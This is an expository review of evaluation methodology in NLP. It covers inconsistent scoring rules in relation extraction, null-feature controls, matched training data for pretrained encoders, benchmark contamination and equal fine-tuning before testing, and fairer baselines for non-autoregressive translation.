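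To measure the effect of the most common mistake, they trained each of their own models five times and scored them under both the Strict and Boundaries rules. On ACE05, a widely used dataset, they estimate that Boundaries scores are 2.5 to 3 points higher than Strict scores, or about 5 percent of the score. For one model built on the pretrained encoder BERT, the difference was 3.3 points (62.9 against 59.6). Differences this large can change the ranking of published results. Wadden and colleagues' 63.4 is a Boundaries score, and subtracting 2.5 points, the low end of the estimate, gives 60.9, which is below the highest Strict score in the review, 62.8.

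Mixing the rules has almost no effect on CoNLL04, where the two scores are 68.0 and 67.8. Each relation in CoNLL04 always joins the same two types of entity, so a system that recognizes "lives in" can infer that it joins a person and a location. In ACE05, the part-whole relation can join nine different pairs of types. The effect therefore has to be measured on each dataset.

The experiments also measured the effect of two other resources that differ between papers. Adding the development set to the training data, as some researchers do, raised the Strict score on ACE05 from 59.6 to 61.2. Replacing BERT with an older encoder that lacks its pretraining lowered the Boundaries score from 62.9 to 52.8. Taillé and colleagues conclude that most recent progress came from pretrained encoders. Several papers had adopted a newer way of marking entities along with those encoders, but Taillé and colleagues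 found no evidence that it helped on these datasets.

They recommend always reporting the Strict score, publishing counts of sentences, entities and relations so that readers can notice altered data, and rerunning the most similar earlier system. In the papers they reviewed, researchers had mostly copied earlier scores and rarely tried to reproduce them.

### Keeping the machinery and removing the information

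A system usually needs extra machinery to read a new signal, such as a second encoder or additional tokens, and the machinery can raise the score by itself. A null-feature control separates the two effects. The experimenter keeps the machinery but replaces the signal with something uninformative, such as one constant label or random words. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

full system − baseline = (null version − baseline) + (full system − null version)

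The machinery accounts for the difference between the baseline and the null version, and the information accounts for the difference between the null version and the full system.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, built a decoder that draws a tree for the translated sentence while writing it. They trained it on grammatical trees from a parser, on the same trees with every label (noun phrase, verb phrase) replaced by a blank one, and on balanced binary trees, which come from repeatedly cutting the sentence in half without regard to grammar. The BLEU scores:

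| Decoder | Japanese to English | German to English | Oromo to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no tree | 21.10 | 32.26 | 10.90 |
| Grammatical trees | 21.59 | 31.93 | 11.43 |
| Grammatical trees, blank labels | 22.72 | 31.21 | 11.35 |
| Balanced binary trees | 23.14 | 32.65 | 13.10 |

The binary trees contain no linguistic information, yet they beat the grammatical trees in all three languages. A reader who saw only the first two rows would credit grammar with a half-point gain in Japanese. Blank labels alone would not have been a sufficient control, because the shape of the tree still carries grammatical information.

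The comparison was still unequal in one way, because the binary-tree version trained on two differently cut trees per sentence. This doubled its training examples and, according to the researchers, raised its scores slightly. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that binary trees are better, but it leaves little reason to attribute the decoder's gains to grammar. The researchers suggest that grammatical trees are harder to use because their depth can vary greatly between sentences of similar length, so the decoder has trouble producing a translation of the right length.

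The same study used blank tags as a control for an older system that writes a grammatical tag along with each word. In Oromo, real tags raised BLEU by 1.65 points and blank tags by 1.06, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on grammatical information. In Japanese, real tags raised BLEU by 1.34 points and blank tags by only 0.21. In German, blank tags did slightly better than real ones.

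Context-aware translation is another case. A translator often needs the preceding sentence, for example to choose between "he" and "it", and many systems have a second encoder to read it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, fed that encoder the real preceding sentence, random words, or one fixed sentence every time. They also varied the dropout rate:

| Input to the second encoder | Chinese to English, dropout 0.1 | Chinese to English, dropout 0.3 | English to German, dropout 0.1 | English to German, dropout 0.3 |
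|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary system) | 18.0 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| Preceding sentence | 19.4 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Random words | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| One fixed sentence | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.3 | 30.8 |

At the lower dropout rate, the preceding sentence appears to add 1.4 BLEU in Chinese, but random words add 1.5. More dropout alone raises the ordinary system to 19.7, above the context system's 19.4 at the lower rate. The systems with a second encoder also had an extra stage of training, but any benefit from it would appear in all three of their rows, so it cannot explain why real context does no better than random words.

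Li and colleagues conclude that the second encoder acts mainly as a source of noise, which keeps the model from memorizing a small training set. When they added random noise to the ordinary encoder's output, English-to-German BLEU was 30.9, compared with 30.7 for a version with real context. Switching off the second encoder at test time did not hurt performance. The benefit of random input and noise also shrank as the training data grew from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs, as expected if the benefit came from preventing memorization.

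One objection is that pronouns barely affect BLEU scores, even though they are where the preceding sentence should help most. Appicharla, Gain and Pal (2023), in *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, therefore tested pronoun translation, and models with random context did well on that too. But a mixture of real and random context was generally best, and they conclude from the models' internal representations that the second encoder does provide information about the surrounding text. The control shows that these models could get their BLEU gains without the preceding sentence, but a different design might still make good use of it.

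### Unequal inputs in a 2026 comparison

Recent systems built from language models can read instructions, definitions and retrieved documents, which creates new ways for inputs to differ. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, present CALON, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that extracts whatever types of entity and relation the user specifies. In one of their relation tests, CALON received gold entities. Most of the baselines had to find their own, and the researchers then matched these to the gold ones and discarded relations that did not fit. They write that the adapted scores "do not isolate relation prediction in the same way". They also ran a test in which each system found its own entities. Average F1 on CrossRE, a set of texts from six subject areas:

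| System | With gold entities for CALON | Each system finds its own entities |
|---|---|---|
| CALON | 45.4 | 36.0 |
| GLiNER2 | 11.6 | 10.1 |
| GLiFormer | 11.0 | 10.6 |

CALON leads GLiNER2 by 33.8 points in the first test and 25.9 in the second, so about 8 points of the first lead came from the gold entities.

CALON and GLiNER2 also received a short description of each relation type, while GLiFormer and several others received only its name. Descriptions raise CALON's score on CrossRE by about 16 points when it has gold entities. The baseline GLiREL, which also received gold entities but only type names, scored 3.6. Without descriptions, CALON would score about 29, and its lead over GLiREL would fall from 42 points to about 26.

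CALON's advantage in relation extraction thus remains after both corrections. The evidence is weaker in entity extraction, where CALON leads GLiFormer by 67.8 to 67.6 on CrossNER. Descriptions typically change such averages by one to three points, so they could account for the whole lead.

A further test of GLiREL shows how many errors gold information can hide. When GLiREL was given only pairs of entities that have a relation, it chose the right relation 40 percent of the time, averaged over 18 test sets. When it also had to reject unrelated pairs, its F1 was 2.6. CALON's accuracy on the related pairs was 79 percent, and its F1 on all pairs was 49.8. A user would have to deal with all the pairs, so the 40 percent accuracy is a poor measure of how useful GLiREL would be.

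### When the feature is the new idea

Sometimes researchers are proposing the feature itself, and comparing against a baseline that also has it would not test the proposal. Niehues and Cho (2017), in *Exploiting Linguistic Resources for Neural Machine Translation Using Multi-task Learning*, trained one network to translate German, tag German words and recognize German names, using separate hand-labelled texts for the last two tasks. It translated up to 1.5 BLEU better than a network trained only on about 185,000 translated sentences. Users can get the full benefit without supplying tags when they translate.

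This comparison supports the claim that labelled text, used in this way, improves translation, but it doesn't show that joint training is the best way to use such text. An older approach is to train a separate tagger on the labelled text and give the tagger's output to the translation system as an extra input. A baseline built that way would test whether joint training works better. The comparison also doesn't show that grammatical information caused the gain. The network was trained on more German than the baseline, and with so little training data, an extra task might help merely by preventing memorization. Training with shuffled labels would help test these explanations, because it would keep the extra text and the extra task while removing the grammatical information.

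Each claim about a new feature needs its own baseline:

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The information in the feature raises the score | The new system with a null feature |
| The new way of using the feature is better than older ways | An older system with the same feature |
| The finished system is better for users | The best existing system as delivered, with no gold annotations on either side |
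| A more accurate version of the feature would help | The new system with predicted annotations, compared with the same system using gold ones |

An older system cannot always use the same features as a newer one. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues added type descriptions to the inputs of two older systems, InstructUIE and GNER, both produced invalid output, so they received only the type names. CALON's lead over them is good evidence for someone choosing between finished systems, but GLiNER2 is the better baseline for judging CALON's method because it can also take the descriptions as input.

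## The same training data

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if they receive the same inputs at test time, because one may have been trained on more or cleaner text. An experimenter who has that text can train the other system on it too, as Antoun and colleagues did with French encoders.

Liu, Ott and colleagues did this in *RoBERTa* (2019) for BERT, the encoder that most of its successors used as a baseline. BERT learned by filling in hidden words in 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia (*BERT*, 2018). XLNet (2019), which learned by predicting words in shuffled order, scored higher, but its best version had also trained on nearly ten times as much text. Liu and colleagues kept BERT's network and hidden-word task, changed other parts of the training, and called the result RoBERTa. The table gives results for the large versions. MNLI tests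 whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, SQuAD 2.0 tests how well it answers questions about a paragraph, and a sequence is a piece of text up to 512 tokens long.

| Model | Training text | Sequences processed (millions) | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| XLNet | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | 1,000 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
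| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 800 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 800 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4,000 | 90.2 | 89.4 |

The best XLNet model's reported gain over BERT on MNLI is 3.2 points. When XLNet is trained on the same text as BERT, the gain is 1.8 points, so the other 1.4 came from extra text and longer training. Even the 1.8 points may not be due to XLNet's training objective. RoBERTa, trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles, scores 89.0 on MNLI to XLNet's 88.4, although XLNet leads by half a point on SQuAD 2.0. This comparison isn't fully matched either, because RoBERTa processed three times as many sequences. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that other methods might improve with more tuning, and they conclude only that BERT's training objective is competitive with the newer ones.

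The best RoBERTa model beat BERT by 3.6 points on MNLI. Of these, 2.4 came with the new training recipe, only 0.3 with ten times as much text, and 0.9 with training five times longer. The split depends on the order of the changes, as in the grids above. Nobody trained RoBERTa for longer on the small collection, so some of the 0.9 may have required the extra text. The added news, web pages and stories also made the text more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of size.

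Even "the same text" is only approximately the same. XLNet's developers had 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after cleaning, while Liu and colleagues had 16. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) lists the book collection as unavailable and puts it at about 985 million words, not 800 million. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) points out that outsiders do not know which copy of Wikipedia BERT's developers used or how they prepared it. *Paloma* (2023) explains that two models trained on the same documents can still see them in a different order, and that fixing the order also means fixing the tokens and the maximum sequence length. Fully identical training would also require equal batch sizes, which is a burden for laboratories with different hardware.

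### When the training text is secret

Older benchmarks usually supplied a training set, and all competitors trained on it. Developers of large language models choose their own training text and often keep it secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the BERT experiment on these models or check whether the text included the test questions.

If the training text included test questions, the test is contaminated, and the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can miss this in their own models because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, their measurements during training look the same as they would for a real improvement. Detecting it takes something extra, such as fresh questions written after the training text was collected. Searching the training text for test questions also helps. A common search looks for 13 tokens in a row that also occur in the test, but *From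 Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that such a match may be only a stock instruction or a repeated template. The same paper reports that the developers of Tulu 3, a family of openly documented models, drop a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2 percent of their test suite.

A model can also have an advantage without having been trained on any test questions. Suppose a benchmark asks which of four gases makes up most of the air, with the options labelled A to D. A contaminated model has been trained on this question and its answer. Another model has not, but it has been trained on 100,000 other four-option questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this second case "training on the test task", their term for any training that draws on knowledge of the tasks in the test. They regard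 it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a similar practice as "biased overtraining" and counts it as a way to deceive the evaluation. On either view, a difference in this kind of training undermines a claim that one method is better than another.

Training text can give a model practice at benchmark tasks in several ways. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instructions with their answers, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of text by their benchmark scores, which can prepare a model for a benchmark without anyone intending it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) targets benchmarks more directly. A classifier scores documents by their similarity to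 benchmark examples, and training uses only the top tenth of the text.

Contamination can also improve a model's scores on benchmarks it was not trained on. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a set of English and French models and deliberately added benchmark data late in training. Scores rose on both the included benchmarks and others that were held out. The gains were limited, and the models did not score far above the best existing ones.

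### Equal practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how much of the recent progress on two popular benchmarks came from training on similar tasks. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects with four-option questions, and GSM8K contains multi-step school mathematics problems. The researchers tested 56 base models, which are models without later training as chat assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers began to mention training on benchmark-like tasks in their reports around then.

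To compare old and new models at equal computation, the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens used about 8.4 × 10²² operations.
- c is the point, on the logarithmic scale, below which more compute does not help. For MMLU it is around 10²² operations.
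- α is the gain in accuracy per unit of log C above that point.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25 percent for four options.
- ε is whatever the formula does not explain.

The estimate of θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. If the old and new models had differed only in compute, these would be large improvements in training methods.

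The researchers couldn't undo the newer models' task-specific training, so they gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model trained on the data three times. The older models, many of which had scored no better than guessing, improved far more, and the newer models' lead disappeared. θ fell to −0.5 points on MMLU and was not significantly different from zero on either benchmark.

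A lead that is not statistically significant may still be nonzero. In a second analysis with a more flexible formula, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Any real improvement on MMLU is therefore probably small. The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a lead of about six points in either direction, but not with the original nineteen.

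Because the fine-tuning settings might have favoured the older models, the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and kept the older models at their original rates. The estimated difference between newer and older models moved from −0.5 to 0.5 points. Equal fine-tuning also removed the gap between models trained on both English and Chinese and those trained mainly on English. The bilingual models had led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K.

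### Creating the advantage and removing it

Equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that practice caused the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created such a lead themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data for one pass. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones, which makes sense if some newer models had little practice. They then fine-tuned the copies and the originals on the same data, and the difference disappeared.

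This experiment shows that the adjustment can remove an advantage known to come from practice, but it doesn't remove every other difference between models. Models with more pretraining compute still score higher after fine-tuning, and the relationship between compute and scores becomes clearer. For older models on MMLU, compute explained 63 percent of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95 percent after 64,000 practice examples.

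Changing the question format helped separate the effect of practice from that of contamination. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) also have four answers per question, but the standard test does not show the model a list of them. It takes the answer that the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Fine-tuning on MMLU's practice questions removed the lead. When the researchers removed the lettered list from MMLU, newer models were no longer significantly ahead there either.

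A model that had memorized the answers would probably have some advantage with or without lettered options, so the lead that appears only with lettered options suggests skill at multiple-choice questions rather than memorization. But this evidence covers only MMLU and similar tests, not GSM8K, which has no options to rearrange.

The adjustment works less well when the practice data differs from the test. The researchers applied it to five harder benchmarks without collecting new practice data. Newer models led on all five before the adjustment. Afterwards, their lead was no longer significant on three, including GPQA, whose publishers restrict access to the questions to prevent contamination. The lead shrank by only 19 percent on MMLU Pro and 33 percent on the hardest part of MATH, and remained significant on both. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most practice questions had four.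 When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Poorly matched practice data therefore explains part of the remaining lead, but some of it may be real progress.

Fine-tuning every model on the same task data also changes conclusions about individual models. In the GSM8K ranking of 56 models, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models at any given amount of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed nearly the same for a given amount of compute. The newest models in the study date from June 2024, so these figures are little guide to how much training on such tasks later models have had.

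### Do different benchmarks now agree?

If unequal training on benchmark tasks distorts model rankings, equal training should make the rankings from different benchmarks more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, with up to 50,000 examples, and used separate validation data to choose among three learning rates. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

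They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For two benchmarks, it is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means reversed rankings. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of 76 percent of the 1,830 pairs of models before fine-tuning and 88 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

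Showing each model five solved examples in its input is a much cheaper kind of preparation. It raised average agreement only to 0.61.

Much of the agreement comes from differences in size. The smallest model has 70 million parameters and the largest 14 billion, and almost any sensible test will rank these two correctly. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed on about 36 percent of pairs. The method therefore helps much less than average when someone can run only one size of model. The researchers also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, so the average covers only benchmarks where fine-tuning improves most models.

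More consistent rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, since fine-tuning might impose an order of its own. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, written after all the models were released. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The consistent order was therefore largely present before fine-tuning, although model size probably contributes to this figure too. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

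### Practice without a training set

Giving models the same fine-tuning requires suitable data, and the result can depend on which data the experimenter picks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

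One proposed method needs only one solved example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model practises on the single example and learns what kind of answer the task requires. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, and the training program rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. If 20 of the 32 attempts give "12", those 20 earn the reward, whether or not 12 is correct. This stage never uses the correct answers to the test questions.

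Repeating the procedure with different starting examples changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. The method also raised the correlation between the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test from 0.58 to 0.91.

Both stages are needed. On a medical diagnosis test, a small model that skipped the solved example ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of cases. Its attempts then nearly always agreed, so they earned the reward without being correct.

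Training on test questions, even with the answers hidden, breaks the usual rule of keeping test data out of training. Wang and Heckel therefore trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to the questions they were trained on.

They then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions had led the original by 27 points on average, but that lead almost disappeared once all the models had the same preparation. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead. It was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, a kind of training data discussed in the next section.

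The 27 points are less certain than they look because the scores before preparation came from earlier papers, while those after it came from Wang and Heckel's own runs. In a similar comparison with a small Llama model, the original's MATH500 score rose from 0.6 to 40.5 after preparation, but the fine-tuned version's score fell from 50.0 to 46.3. Some of the change may therefore come from different test conditions. The original's 40-point rise is probably too large for test conditions alone to explain, and it supports the view that the model could already solve many of the problems but did not answer in the required form.

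### Objections to equal preparation

A claim about a whole system doesn't need to correct for differences in preparation, because a buyer may want the preparation as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing models as delivered to find out whether they are ready for use. A Pythia model that scores at chance on MMLU is a poor choice for a company that wants to use it immediately, even if further training might improve it.

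However, the buyer benefits only if the practice suits the intended use. Newer models lost their lead on MMLU when the lettered options were removed from the questions, and few customers ask questions in that format. Mathematics practice is harder to dismiss, because the 600,000 problems used for GSM8K may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the form of the test. In that case the newer models' lead reflected a real skill, but an older model could acquire it with about 200 million tokens of extra training, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining.

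Suitable practice data may not exist. Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and they ask future benchmark designers to supply such data. The data need not closely resemble the test, since MMLU's practice questions were enough for ARC and HellaSwag. But the MMLU Pro results show that poorly matched data does not remove all of the advantage. Wang and Heckel's method needs no dataset when the most common answer is a useful guide. They do not recommend it for writing programs, where agreement among attempts does not reliably indicate correctness.

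None of these methods helps if a company does not let outsiders fine-tune its model. Zhang and colleagues reply that the company is at fault. That may be fair, but outsiders can still compare such models only by their scores as delivered, which can support a system claim but not a claim about potential.

The choice of practice data could also affect which model scores highest. Wang and Heckel's 16-point range comes from a single model, so it is not evidence that the ranking changes. If a different dataset raised or lowered every score equally, the ranking would stay the same. But models that have already seen a dataset may gain less from it than other models do, in which case choosing it would favour the others. Repeating the comparison with several datasets would test whether the ranking depends on the dataset, but would require more training runs.

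Fine-tuning already takes considerable computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 processor-hours to fine-tune the 56 models, compared with 400 to test them. Wang and Heckel found that evaluating one small model on GSM8K took 19 minutes with an ordinary test, about two hours with their method, and more than ten hours with ordinary fine-tuning.

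## Parallel translation models against stronger baselines

Parallel (non-autoregressive) translation models write all the words of a sentence at once. Gu and colleagues' first such model was much faster than an autoregressive one, and its successors closed much of the gap in quality. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, long gave the parallel models an advantage in these comparisons. From 2020 on, several groups repeated the comparison with better baselines, and much of the reported gain disappeared.

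### Training on a teacher's translations

Most developers of parallel models first train an autoregressive model, the teacher, on the original human translations. They then use the teacher to translate all the source sentences, and train the parallel model on these translations instead of the human ones.

Parallel models can combine words from two correct translations, such as "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", because they choose each word independently. If human translators used the two equally often, half of the model's outputs would be mixtures. If the model instead learns from a teacher model that always writes "Danke schön", it has only one combination to learn. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, describes the teacher's translations as more deterministic and easier to learn.

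Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?*, trained parallel and autoregressive models on both original and distilled text. From German to English, distillation raised a plain parallel model from 16.9 to 27.6 BLEU, but an autoregressive one only from 31.9 to 32.0.

An autoregressive baseline can also train on distilled text, but in many early papers it did not. *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder* (Kasai, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) lists five papers that compared distilled parallel models with undistilled baselines. This was one of three faults it identified in the usual comparison. The table shows the paper's English-to-German BLEU scores with and without distillation, with a large Transformer as the teacher. DisCo and Imputer are parallel models that draft the whole sentence and then revise it over several rounds.

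| Model | Human translations | Distilled text |
|---|---|---|
| DisCo | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Imputer, eight rounds | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Autoregressive, standard layout | 27.4 | 28.3 |
| Autoregressive, one-layer decoder | 26.9 | 28.3 |

When only Imputer is trained on distilled text, its reported score is 0.5 points higher than the standard baseline's (27.9 vs. 27.4). Imputer trails the baseline by 0.4 points when both are trained on distilled text, and by 2.4 when neither is. DisCo ties the baseline when only DisCo uses distilled text, but trails by 0.9 points when both do and by 2.6 when neither does.

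Distilled text does not always help the baseline, however. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, a standard Transformer gained only 0.3 points from training on text distilled from a teacher of its own size. Li, Zhang and colleagues' autoregressive model lost 0.5 points with distilled text when translating from English to Romanian. A fair comparison therefore requires training the baseline on whichever text, original or distilled, gives it better results.

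### Too many layers in the decoder

The second fault was how the baseline divided its layers. The standard Transformer has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. The encoder runs once, processing all the source tokens in parallel, but an autoregressive decoder runs through all its layers again for every token it generates. For a 25-token translation, 6 + 25 × 6 = 156 layers must run one after another. Kasai and colleagues built a baseline with twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer, which reduces the count to 12 + 25 × 1 = 37. A parallel model with the standard layout and four rounds of revision needs 6 + 4 × 6 = 30.

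The next table compares this baseline with DisCo, which took 4.8 rounds on average, and with CMLM, another parallel model that works in rounds. All the models trained on distilled text. Speeds are relative to the standard autoregressive model, and a batch is a group of sentences that the processor translates together.

| Model | Layers in sequence (25 tokens) | BLEU, English to German | Speed, one sentence at a time | Speed, largest batches |
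|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 6 + 6 layers | 156 | 28.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Autoregressive, 12 + 1 layers | 37 | 28.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| CMLM, four rounds | 30 | 26.7 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| CMLM, ten rounds | 66 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| DisCo | 35 | 27.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

CMLM with four rounds is 4.4 times as fast as the standard baseline on single sentences, but scores 1.6 BLEU lower. It is only 1.8 times as fast as the one-layer decoder and scores lower by the same amount. With ten rounds, it is both slower and worse than the one-layer decoder.

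The new layout lowers translation quality in some languages. From English to Romanian, it reduced the autoregressive model's score by 0.8 BLEU to 33.8, below Imputer's 34.4.

Kasai and colleagues also tried the one-layer decoder on parallel models, since those might have been using the wrong layout too. With it, CMLM scored two points lower at four rounds. They then gave each parallel model twelve encoder layers and as many decoder layers as it could run in the time the new baseline takes. The parallel models' scores rose but stayed well below the baseline's.

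Parallel decoders seem to need the extra layers to handle German word order. When the researchers rearranged the English words into German order beforehand, DisCo gained 4.8 BLEU with a one-layer decoder and 3.6 with six layers. The autoregressive models gained 4.3 with either decoder depth.

### One sentence at a time, or many

The third fault was that researchers usually measured speed on one sentence at a time. With the largest batches that fit in memory, every parallel model in the table is slower than even the standard baseline.

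Parallel decoding does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. *Reviser* (2026) puts a 128-token translation at 31.19 billion operations for a one-pass parallel model and 31.04 billion for an autoregressive model of the same size. A graphics processor can do many operations at once. An autoregressive model translating a single sentence leaves most of that capacity idle, while a parallel model uses it to work on all the positions together. With many sentences in a batch, the autoregressive model can fill the processor by writing the next token of each sentence at the same time. Models that revise their output also repeat the decoder's work in every round.

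In Kasai and colleagues' tests, the parallel models lost their speed advantage at about 50 sentences per batch. They were slow with the largest batches partly because they tried five candidate lengths for each sentence. With one candidate, they ran at 0.6 to 0.9 times the speed of the standard baseline, and their English-to-German score fell by about half a BLEU point.

Helcl, Haddow and Birch (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, chose a baseline whose developers had optimized it for speed. It was the University of Edinburgh's entry in a 2021 contest for efficient translation, and it has a deep encoder and a shallow decoder. Their own parallel model needs only one pass and was among the best of its kind on the usual test set, with 28.4 BLEU. They timed the systems on a million sentences and scored quality on a newer test with three references per sentence, which raises BLEU.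 Times are in seconds:

| System | BLEU | COMET (2020 version) | Graphics processor, one sentence at a time | Graphics processor, batches | 36-core ordinary processor, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel model | 47.8 | 0.149 | 7,020 | 782 | 7,434 |
| Its autoregressive teacher | 50.5 | 0.411 | over 86,400 | 1,918 | 9,090 |
| Edinburgh's system | 55.3 | 0.527 | 16,851 | 140 | 500 |

Translating one sentence at a time, the parallel model is more than 12 times as fast as its teacher but only 2.4 times as fast as Edinburgh's system. In batches on the same GPU, it takes 5.6 times as long as Edinburgh's system, and on the CPU it takes about 15 times as long.

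This table compares finished systems. Edinburgh's team had built theirs for a speed contest, so the table does not separate the effect of the decoding method from the effect of their engineering. It is still the more useful comparison for someone choosing a translation system.

Helcl and colleagues conclude that no compelling use for parallel models remains. Edinburgh's system takes about 17 milliseconds to translate a single sentence, and Helcl and colleagues argue that users cannot perceive delays this short.

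### The same test set, different BLEU scores

The quality scores in this literature were also hard to compare. Schmidt and colleagues found that BLEU differed by up to 1.7 points depending on whether researchers scored against processed or original references. They traced one case to German quotation marks. The teacher model's translations never contained these marks, so the vocabulary built from those translations lacked them. When researchers processed the reference translations with this vocabulary, the software replaced the marks with a symbol for unknown words, and scoring against the altered references inflated BLEU.

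A 1.7-point error is larger than most differences in Kasai and colleagues' tables. It can make a parallel model appear to match an autoregressive one if the two scores come from different papers.

Romanian scores vary even more. Schmidt and colleagues' teacher scores 24.0 from English to Romanian, while Kasai and colleagues' standard model scores 34.6 on the same test set. Several earlier papers had removed the accents and other marks from Romanian letters before scoring, which makes the task easier. Schmidt and colleagues kept the marks because a correct translation needs them. They attribute the gap between their scores and earlier ones to this choice and to differences in how the text was split into tokens. They recommend sacreBLEU, a program that prepares the references itself, so that every paper prepares them the same way.

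They also measured how much of the speed advantage remains on single sentences. Their faster baseline has eleven encoder layers and two decoder layers, and is trained on distilled text. It also uses a short list of likely output words for each sentence and a form of attention that needs less computation.

| Model | BLEU, English to German | Graphics processor (ms per sentence) | One thread of an ordinary processor (ms per sentence) |
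|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer with beam search | 26.8 | 212.8 | 1,272.4 |
| Faster autoregressive baseline | 26.7 | 82.7 | 188.3 |
| Parallel model, one pass | 25.8 | 11.9 | 72.5 |

The parallel model is about 18 times as fast as the standard Transformer on both the GPU and the CPU. Against the faster baseline, the ratio falls to 7 on the GPU and 2.6 on the CPU. That is still a larger advantage than Kasai and colleagues found, mainly because the model works in a single pass, without rounds of revision.

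The result for ordinary processors may not hold against an even faster baseline. Helcl and colleagues did not report times on a single processor core because their parallel models were so much slower than the optimized autoregressive systems. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their Python programs lack many of those systems' low-level optimizations.

### Errors that BLEU misses

Translation models with equal BLEU scores can still differ in quality. Schmidt and colleagues asked professional translators to rate translations from 0 to 100. From German to English, their best parallel and autoregressive models had the same BLEU score, but the translators rated the autoregressive one 1.1 points higher. From English to German, the autoregressive model scored 0.9 BLEU higher, and the translators rated it 7.5 points higher.

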